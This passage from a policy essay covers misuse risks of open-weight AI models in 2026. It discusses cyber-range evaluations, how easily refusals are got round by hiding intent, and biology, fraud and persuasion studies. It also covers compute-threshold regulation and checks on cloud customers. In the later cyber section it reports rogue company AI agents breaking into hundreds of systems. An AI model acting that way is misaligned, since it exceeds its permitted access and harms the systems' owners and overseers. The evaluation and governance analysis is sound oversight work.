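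The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, so these prices overstate its advantage. But on short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, the cost per task was $0.28 with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5. An attacker with tasks that simple could save about 98% by switching from Opus 4.5 to V4-Pro, without training anything.

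Later that month AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the flawed software and the patch that repairs it, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It earns partial credit for intermediate stages, such as causing a crash.

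In December AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares Moonshot's next model with a closed model from June to which Anthropic restricts access. AISI used three new ranges with stronger security. One of them, Doing Life, is a small company network with real-time antivirus software on every machine (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

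| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | GLM-5.2: 11; Kimi K3: 17 | Best American models: 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Best two models: 6 and 7 of 10 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | GLM-5.2: 24%; Kimi K3: 32% | Top American models: 76% |
| ExploitBench, flaws that gave full control | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Best models: 20 of 41 on average |
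| Doing Life, completed attempts | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, harder version | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 success | Mythos 5: none |
| Zero Energy, the hardest range | Kimi K3.1 Pro: none | Mythos 5: none; GPT-6 Astra: completed |

The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. By that comparison, K3 is a little under half as good as the leaders. This overstates its ability if the attacker needs a complete attack, because K3 never reached the final stage of ExploitBench, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The gap in overall scores between K3 and ordinary commercial models was much smaller. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, both with some of their safeguards switched off.

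K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 about five months after Mythos 5 came out, even though Moonshot had reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Mythos 5 was no longer the best closed model by December, so the result fits AISI's view that open models have improved while their lag behind closed models has stayed roughly the same.

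Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and those cost the same, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten pays about $140 per success, which is less than a competent security specialist would charge for a day's work.

Refusals were hardly an obstacle in any of these tests. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and V4-Pro's few refusals disappeared when AISI asked again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none when CAISI simply gave it ten ExploitBench tasks. Hackers don't have to reveal their purpose, so GLM-5.2's safeguards would probably stop only careless ones.

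### What the simulations leave out

All these ranges are easier to attack than a real network. The Last Ones has no defenders, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers made sure a route to the goal exists. The model also starts inside the network, whereas a real attacker first has to get in. The new ranges add some defensive software but still have no people responding to the attack, and AISI cautions that success on them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

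The absence of defenders in the tests matters most when estimating the cost per success. On a cyber range, the seven failures that accompany three successes use up only computing time, but in a real company any one of them could expose the attacker. A real attacker also has to choose a victim worth attacking and turn access into money, which the tests don't cover.

In another respect, the ranges understate what attackers could do, because the model works alone. A skilled criminal could take over where the model stalls, or use it only for the parts it does well. Many real networks are also badly defended. AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's one complete run that it could attack small, vulnerable company systems by itself once someone had given it access. This ability is modest by professional hackers' standards, but many small companies have systems that vulnerable.

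None of these tests measures what an attacker could add by training. The closest evidence is CAISI's scores for two versions of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model with different post-training. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, the original R1 scored 16.7% and the May 2025 version scored 35.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the score rose only from 87.5% to 89.0%. Better post-training can therefore improve hacking a lot even when it adds little knowledge. But a company with hundreds of GPUs did this post-training, on a model that was still weak at hacking, and OpenAI found much less room for improvement in gpt-oss.

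### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

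There seems to be no public count of how many of these attacks used open models, and no publicly known case from this period in which the attackers trained the model themselves. So real events give premise 4 some support, but the evidence doesn't link them to cheap reinforcement learning.

This absence is weaker evidence than it would be for closed models. When criminals misuse a hosted model, the provider can find the conversations in its records and publish a report. A criminal who runs a model privately leaves no such record, and the victim of an intrusion doesn't learn which model helped plan it. Even investigators who recovered the weights from a seized computer would have to compare them with public versions to tell whether the owner had trained the model further. Known cases therefore probably understate the use of open models, and especially of home-trained ones.

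The timing is consistent with open models contributing to the rise but doesn't prove that they did. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out before September. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model of the year, can't have started the rise because its weights weren't released until November. Closed models also improved over the same months, and the trade in resold access suggests that some criminals prefer them even when an open model is free.

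Two other developments of 2026 are easy to mistake for evidence of misuse. The first is that people disclosed so many serious software flaws in October, including one in the coding platform GitLab, that the month became known as "Black October". Attackers can exploit disclosed flaws, but defenders with AI tools also find flaws, so part of any surge in disclosures comes from people repairing software. The second is that AI companies' own agents caused breaches. Pazzanese (2026) writes in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems. Those breaches show that current models can get into real networks, which removes some of the doubts about simulations. But the models belonged to the richest developers, and no criminal was directing them.

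### Biology

Open models score nearly as high as the best closed ones on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test, CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 and 93% for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. R1 scored 71.5% on the same test in early 2025. The gap between the two newer models is small partly because the test is easy for them, which leaves little room for their scores to differ.

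CAISI gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biology questions. It answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on them.

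CAISI's biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. A detailed wrong answer therefore counts as a failure of safeguards, although it could waste months of a would-be attacker's time. Even correct answers may not help much, because laboratory work also takes materials, equipment and manual skill. A beginner may not notice that a step has gone wrong, and so won't know what to ask.

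Experiments with people are the only good way to measure how much language models help novices with laboratory work, but they are slow and expensive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to working with viruses. Half could use leading language models and half had only the internet. About 5% of the people with language models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those without. This difference is too small to be meaningful, and there is no sign that the models helped novices complete the whole procedure. The models may have helped a little with individual tasks, since the people who had them did better on four of the five.

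That result can't settle the question for late 2026, because the experiment used models from mid-2025 and so few people in either group finished that it could have missed a moderate benefit. It also didn't test trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from a model's knowledge. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high score on a biology exam as proof that a model could guide a beginner through an experiment.

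Cheap reinforcement learning probably adds less in biology than in hacking, because no program can check whether a laboratory procedure worked. A malicious user would have to train on written questions and hope that the gains carried over. When OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss, the model's scores rose, mostly because OpenAI had removed its refusals and given it a web browser.

A hacker can often fail many times and keep trying, but each attempt in a laboratory takes materials and days of work, so a low success rate soon makes the work impractical. But one success in biology could do far more harm than a single break-in. Biology therefore remains a serious worry even though there is only limited evidence that models provide practical help, and a good record so far is less reassuring than it would be for a common crime.

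### Fraud and persuasion

In spear phishing, a form of fraud, language models had matched human experts by 2024. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) tested emails containing a link on 101 volunteers. For one group, language models collected public information about each person and wrote a personal message without human help, and 54% clicked the link. Messages written by human experts also got 54%, while ordinary spam got 12%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for models and experts could differ quite a lot, but there is little doubt that both beat spam.

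To turn clicks into stolen money, a fraudster also needs email accounts that filters don't block, a convincing reason for the victim to pay, and a way to receive the money without getting caught. Better writing helps with only some of these.

Fraudulent messages are already cheap to generate. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price of $10 per million output tokens, a million messages of 300 tokens each would cost $3,000, or 0.3 cents per message. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each message, the total would rise to $23,000. A fraudster could cut this cost sharply by running a small model on their own graphics card, but the saving matters mainly for crude mass fraud.

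It is also hard to use reinforcement learning to make a model better at fraud. A payment is a clear enough signal of success, but only real victims can provide it. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, and one person's replies to 16 versions of a scam would not be independent. A fraudster could train the model against a simulated victim instead, but it might learn to fool only the simulation.

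In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured how much their opinions changed. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring the conversation to the person and using a larger model had smaller effects.

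The most effective form of post-training used a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the main model generated several replies and the second model selected one. This made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time.

This result comes closest to the original worry of all the results on harmful tasks, because a small model that fits on one graphics card caught up with a model from a leading laboratory. But the second model needed data from tens of thousands of conversations with people, which cheap computing doesn't provide. At an assumed $2 per participant, 50,000 conversations would cost $100,000. Writing several replies and discarding all but one also multiplies the running cost. An actor who already talks to large numbers of people, such as a political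 campaign or a state propaganda agency, could collect the data much more easily than a lone extremist.

The more persuasive methods worked mainly by filling the conversation with factual claims, and they also tended to make those claims less accurate. A propagandist, unlike an honest campaigner, would not be bothered by the inaccuracy.

The experiments may overstate how persuasive models would be elsewhere, because the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a model. A propagandist would first have to find willing people. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among terrorists' main uses of AI, because models make persuasive text, images and video so cheap to produce. It predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorists would still need to find an audience for their propaganda,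 and other people's content is also becoming cheaper to produce.

### Acceleration or disaster

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the best-known case in 2026 that people were exaggerating the danger of open models. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April with warnings about its hacking ability, and Lambert thought the open model GLM-5.3 had reached the same level by about September. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Mythos had leaked in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing problem.

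In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after Black October, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by his earlier claim but admits to being nervous. He no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent period in which companies have to change how they maintain software. He still distinguishes between technology companies working extra hard and public infrastructure going down, and he thinks only the former has happened.

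He contrasts his view with three statements from April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos because attackers would have unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all software. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

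Lambert's strongest point is that harm takes several steps. He cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a previously unknown way to attack the Firefox browser. The attack could have copied files from the computer of anyone who visited a specially made website, but an attacker would still have had to set up the site and get people to visit it. Those steps are a bigger obstacle for a lone attacker with one exploit than for organised criminals, who have been luring people to malicious websites for decades and mainly lacked good exploits.

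His argument about April has a bigger weakness. Defenders with access to the best closed models had months to find and repair flaws before GLM-5.3 came out. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had the same tool before most of those repairs were made. A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release therefore shows that the world could cope with such a model after some preparation. A month is also a short time to judge by, since criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not discover or disclose an intrusion until much later.

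The reports from November and December partly support both sides. The British agency's description of faster and cheaper attacks by familiar methods closely resembles the acceleration Lambert predicted. The FBI's warning about critical infrastructure is closer to what the others feared, though an attempt to attack infrastructure is different from a successful attack. Martin quotes the same British agency's forecast that today's best closed models will probably have open equivalents in 2027, so even a correct verdict on GLM-5.3 may soon be out of date.

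People also disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, points to his company, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. He thinks that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both views are plausible, and they probably apply to different victims. Hugging Face employs people who can use a new model during an attack, and few hospitals do.

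### Terrorism and the Belfer Center's predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, written by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) for Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack aided by AI might happen, whether by hacking or with biological or chemical weapons. In an interview with Pazzanese, Stephen Casper defined a major event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. He and his co-authors took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI.

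Casper also told Pazzanese that he expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. An attack that relied on a well-safeguarded closed model would count against his prediction. But someone would need to define good safeguards in advance. Otherwise, any closed model that helped a terrorist would look poorly safeguarded in hindsight, and the prediction could hardly fail.

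The thresholds leave out much of the harm that has already occurred. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI helped someone with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. According to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, these cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. That averages little more than two deaths per case, so such harm could continue for years without a single event that meets Casper's definition. Some or all of these deaths might have happened without AI.

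The same organisation tested 27 leading models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. About a third of the responses contained help that an attacker could use, and open models without their safety controls complied with nearly every request. The prompts were single questions, so the results don't show whether a model could help someone through a long plan. Official testing won't fill the gap soon, because, as Hadley points out, the American government's agreements with AI companies cover hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and there seem to be no plans to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism.

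Sceptics doubt that terrorists will want sophisticated AI. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that many of the expected threats remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. That preference gives good reason to doubt that many will train their own models, which takes patience and often fails, but they may still use a chatbot or a downloaded model without safeguards, since these are also cheap and easy to adapt.

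An attack using an unmodified downloaded model would fit Casper's prediction just as well as one using a model the attackers had trained for the purpose. So even if the prediction came true, that wouldn't by itself support the worry about cheap training.

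## Monitoring large training runs and computing providers

No compute threshold now in law would have applied to the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, and none would have singled out its base model as especially risky. The second gap matters more, because cheap training achieves little without a strong base model. Premise 5 therefore holds for thresholds. Checks by companies that rent out processors could cover somewhat more training runs, but not those on someone's own graphics card.

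### Why governments count compute

Regulators want to know which models are dangerous, but testing is slow and can't start until a model exists. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains that for years models improved fairly predictably as developers used more compute, so governments could use compute to estimate capability. A high compute threshold applies to only a handful of systems and doesn't affect the rest of the industry.

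The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also give practical reasons for using training compute. It combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission still calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Under these rules, developers do the counting themselves, and legal duties begin once the total passes the limit. The guidelines let them use the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, or work from the hardware:

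$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

$N$ is the number of processors, $L$ the time they run, $H$ their peak speed and $U$ the fraction of that speed they reach. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

Reinforcement learning makes $U$ hard to guess. An outsider who knew only R1-Zero's GPU-hours, and assumed the processors worked as efficiently as in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, would estimate 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about twenty times too many. DeepSeek could have calculated the correct figure, but a cloud company monitoring the processors from outside could not.

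### The thresholds in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models, summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP. Its provider must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties but not from the systemic-risk duties.

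People who modify someone else's model become its legal provider only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. Those who become providers need to document only their changes, unless the original was a systemic-risk model.

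The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

*California SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act will define covered developers in nearly the same way from January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

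The United States has no federal threshold in force. President Biden's order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have since proposed the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026) calls much weaker in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, so a federal law could also remove the thresholds in California and New York.

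A much stricter proposal comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The team's draft international agreement, as described in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), would require declaration, approval and oversight of training runs above 10²² FLOP. It would prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP and any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

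Most political pressure on the existing thresholds is to raise them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to spare local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, although dozens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising the threshold would keep the list of covered models short, but it would also put the threshold even further above the compute used in cheap training.

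California's legislators acknowledged this limit in the law's preamble, which says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it is instructed to keep them focused on the frontier and on "well-resourced" developers.

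### What counts towards the total

California and New York explicitly include reinforcement learning in a model's total training compute, along with the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. At the largest companies, post-training alone may be enough to reach California's threshold. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP to post-train Grok 4.

How California's law applies to someone who modifies a downloaded model is less clear. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The most natural reading excludes someone who adds a small training run to another company's much larger one, but Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

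The EU guidelines' general rule for counting compute covers reinforcement learning, though the guidelines don't name it. For the 10²⁵ threshold, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, especially any that directly updates its parameters. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same logic, so does the compute for all 16 attempts in a GRPO group, including the failures.

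For models below the systemic-risk level, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Compute used to generate attempts arguably doesn't qualify. In Epoch AI's formula for R1-Zero, generation makes up half of the FLOP, so excluding it could halve the total.

Distillation is the largest omission. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher model and publicly available synthetic data. A student model can therefore gain much of R1's ability without anyone counting the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train R1. The guidelines also exclude the training of reward and value models.

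New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model, however little compute its own training used. The legislature removed that clause in March 2026, when it adopted California's definition. The clause would not have covered models distilled from R1, because R1 itself was below the threshold, but it could have covered small models distilled from the best closed models.

### R1 and a $42 run against each threshold

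DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's early estimate for R1's reinforcement learning was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A calculation from the training settings published later gives 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for R1-Zero. Adding R1's own reinforcement learning stage, with its compute estimated in proportion to its GPU-hours, brings the total to about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

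The $42 run for Open-RS3 used four A40 processors for a day. At their full advertised speed of 150 trillion operations per second each, they could have performed at most about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the true figure is probably far lower.

The table treats each reinforcement learning run as the work of an outsider who had downloaded the starting model.

| Rule | V3 pretraining, 3.3 × 10²⁴ | R1, early estimate, 6.1 × 10²³ | R1, published settings, 9 × 10²¹ | $42 run, at most 5 × 10¹⁹ |
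|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose, 10²³ | Covered | One-third rule applies instead | One-third rule applies instead | One-third rule applies instead |
| EU one-third rule | Not relevant | Not covered: 18% of V3 | Not covered: 0.3% of V3 | Not covered: under 0.1% of its starting model |
| EU systemic risk, 10²⁵ | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California and New York, 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
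| MIRI monitoring, 10²² | Covered | Covered | Just below | Not covered |
| MIRI post-training ban, 10²³ | Not relevant | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| MIRI training ban, 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Allowed by this limit | Allowed | Allowed |

DeepSeek trained both models itself, so the EU would add the compute from the two stages together. The total is still below 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on either estimate, less than half of the systemic-risk threshold. Kimi K2.5, a much stronger open-weight model from January 2026, was also below the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but it would have to decide case by case.

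R1 is so close to MIRI's monitoring threshold that we can't be sure which side it falls on. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 8,000 tokens instead of 4,000, that stage alone would have taken about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. An inspector who relied on GPU-hours and assumed the GPUs ran as efficiently as in pretraining would have concluded that the training broke the ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

Reaching a FLOP threshold through reinforcement learning is also expensive. This table converts the thresholds to dollars at $2 per GPU-hour, using V3's efficiency for pretraining and R1-Zero's for reinforcement learning.

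| Threshold in FLOP | Cost through pretraining | Cost through reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | $17,000 | $320,000 |
| 10²³ | $170,000 | $3.2 million |
| 10²⁴ | $1.7 million | $32 million |
| 10²⁵ | $17 million | $320 million |
| 10²⁶ | $170 million | $3.2 billion |

The last column would be about 60% lower if the attempts were twice as long, and newer software wastes less time. Still, by these figures someone could spend around $35 million on reinforcement learning for V3 before becoming its provider under the one-third rule. The Commission expected the rule to cover few modifications at first and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It reasoned that changing a model significantly would take compute in proportion to the model's size. The robot puzzles and the other reinforcement learning experiments show that this isn't always true.

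Of these rules, only MIRI's agreement could have prevented R1, and it would have done so by prohibiting V3. Such a ban might prevent stronger future base models, but it can't affect those that people have already downloaded. A $42 run on any of those would remain legal and unmonitored.

The EU's rules might also not cover someone who trains a model for private use, because they apply when a provider places a model on the market. Ord thinks this leaves a gap for models that companies don't release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that the rules may still apply to some of these models. The Commission's examples include internal use that affects people's rights. A fraudster's private model might conceivably meet that description, but the fraudster would not file the required paperwork.

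### Ord's argument about inference

Thresholds depend on a stable relationship between training compute and capability. Ord argues that inference compute weakens this relationship. He cites a 2023 Epoch AI analysis that found that using ten times more compute to answer a question can help as much as three to ten times more pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore match one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute.

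The extra running cost would be too high for a chatbot with millions of users, which would make the model less attractive to copy or steal for such a service. Someone who needs only a few answers might be able to afford it, and Ord gives the example of a person seeking the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon. Some models below a threshold would therefore be good enough for that person.

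Ord's other concern is inference during training. A developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give the same answers quickly, and then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. At each stage, the current network played 25,000 games against itself using a search through possible moves, then learned to predict the results of that search. After 40 days, the network played at a professional level without search and far above the best humans with search.

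Nobody had shown that this works for language models in general when Ord wrote in October 2025. If it does, a company could greatly improve a model without releasing anything, and governments might not know. A count of the compute used would include the extra inference, but a regulator that acts only when a model is released would learn of the improvement late.

Ord wants to keep thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be the ones with the most training compute. He suggests keeping the 10²⁶ limit and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, for models post-trained to reason at length. R1 would have been above that lower limit, although its total training compute was below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and California's. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter models would have been below it, since their base model took only about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to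 train. He also suggests thresholds based on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU could set these under its power to designate models, but SB 53 doesn't allow them.

### The reply and what it leaves open

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument in August 2026, during a fellowship with MIRI's technical governance team. He combined public benchmark results with estimates of each model's training compute, then compared models that had used similar numbers of tokens to answer the questions. In every half-year he examined, scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

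He estimates that one order of magnitude of training compute is worth about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, so a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference to get the same score. In his example, the factor is only about 14. To reach 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens and those with ten times more training needed 111,300.

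Neither figure contradicts Ord. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, moving three orders of magnitude, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, would take about 16,000 times more inference, compared with Ord's 10,000. Each token from a smaller model also takes less compute, so the extra compute needed is probably lower than the token counts suggest.

The reply therefore depends on the gains from extra inference levelling off. If a model stops improving after ten or a hundred times more inference, nobody can keep substituting inference for training across three orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this for ordinary reasoning, where a model writes one long answer. A comparison of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models also suggests that extra thinking can't make up for a model's small size on hard problems. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a scientific coding test,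 though the smaller one gained more on a test of simulated customer service.

However, the number of tokens that models can use before their performance levels off has generally grown over time. The data are also limited, and most training figures for closed models are estimates. Ruiloba Portilla did not test repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a program keeps the one that works. This kind of inference would matter most to a hacker who can check attempts automatically. Researchers have found that the share of problems solved keeps rising over hundreds of attempts.

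The reply offers little reassurance about cheap post-training because it covers what inference can do for models that companies have already post-trained, not how much ability a small amount of post-training adds to a given base model. Ruiloba Portilla does cite an estimate that training a model to reason improved its performance on three benchmarks as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. By that estimate, reasoning training would make V3 perform like a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Based on the published settings, R1's reinforcement learning added only 0.3% to the FLOP count.

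The three benchmarks in this comparison cover mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training helps most, so a tenfold gain on them doesn't mean a tenfold gain in laboratory advice or persuasion. But under a rule that adds up FLOP, turning a base model into a reasoning model barely changes the total.

Ruiloba Portilla accepts that Ord's argument about training on a model's own output still holds. The cost of running one collection of benchmarks at a fixed level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging his data give factors from 27 to 32,000. As inference gets cheaper, so do worked solutions for training other models. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had already cost only about $10,000, and public sets of examples are free to download.

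### Know-your-customer checks

A government could require companies that rent out processors to identify their customers, rather than rely on developers to report themselves. Banks have had similar duties for decades. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for large compute providers.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. California's legislature went further that year by passing SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to ask for the identity and business purpose of any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill.

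Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule, and this removed the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks relied on an earlier order from 2021, so the government could still revive them. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models place their duties on developers, and none requires a cloud company to ask what a customer is training. Sanctions and export controls still restrict some customers, but otherwise any checks depend largely on each cloud company's own policies.

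A cloud company can see who pays, which processors they rent and for how long, and how much data moves between machines. It doesn't normally read the customer's files, and it can't easily tell what a model is for. Reinforcement learning is especially easy to confuse with ordinary use of a model, because the processors spend most of their time generating text.

Customer checks make the most sense for large orders. Few customers rent 512 linked processors for almost 12 days, as R1's reinforcement learning required, so asking them for proof of identity and a stated purpose would not be much of a burden. A group under sanctions might then have to use a front company, and investigators would have records to follow.

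The same checks would be far less useful for small orders. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers who rent eight processors or fewer, and ten of them plan to misuse a model. Even a very good screening system, which flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest, would produce about 1,000 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but false alarms would far outnumber correct flags in any realistic case, because nearly everyone who rents a few processors for a day has an innocent purpose.

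Extending checks to smaller customers would also reduce privacy for more people. Identity documents are attractive to thieves, and a journalist or dissident may have good reasons not to hand them over. To find out what a customer is training, the provider would have to inspect code and data, and many businesses rent cloud services on the understanding that it won't. Some customers would move to providers in other countries or buy their own processors. Ord also expects know-your-customer rules to become less effective as inference becomes more important, because many more companies can supply inference than can host a huge training run.

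### Private and scattered processors

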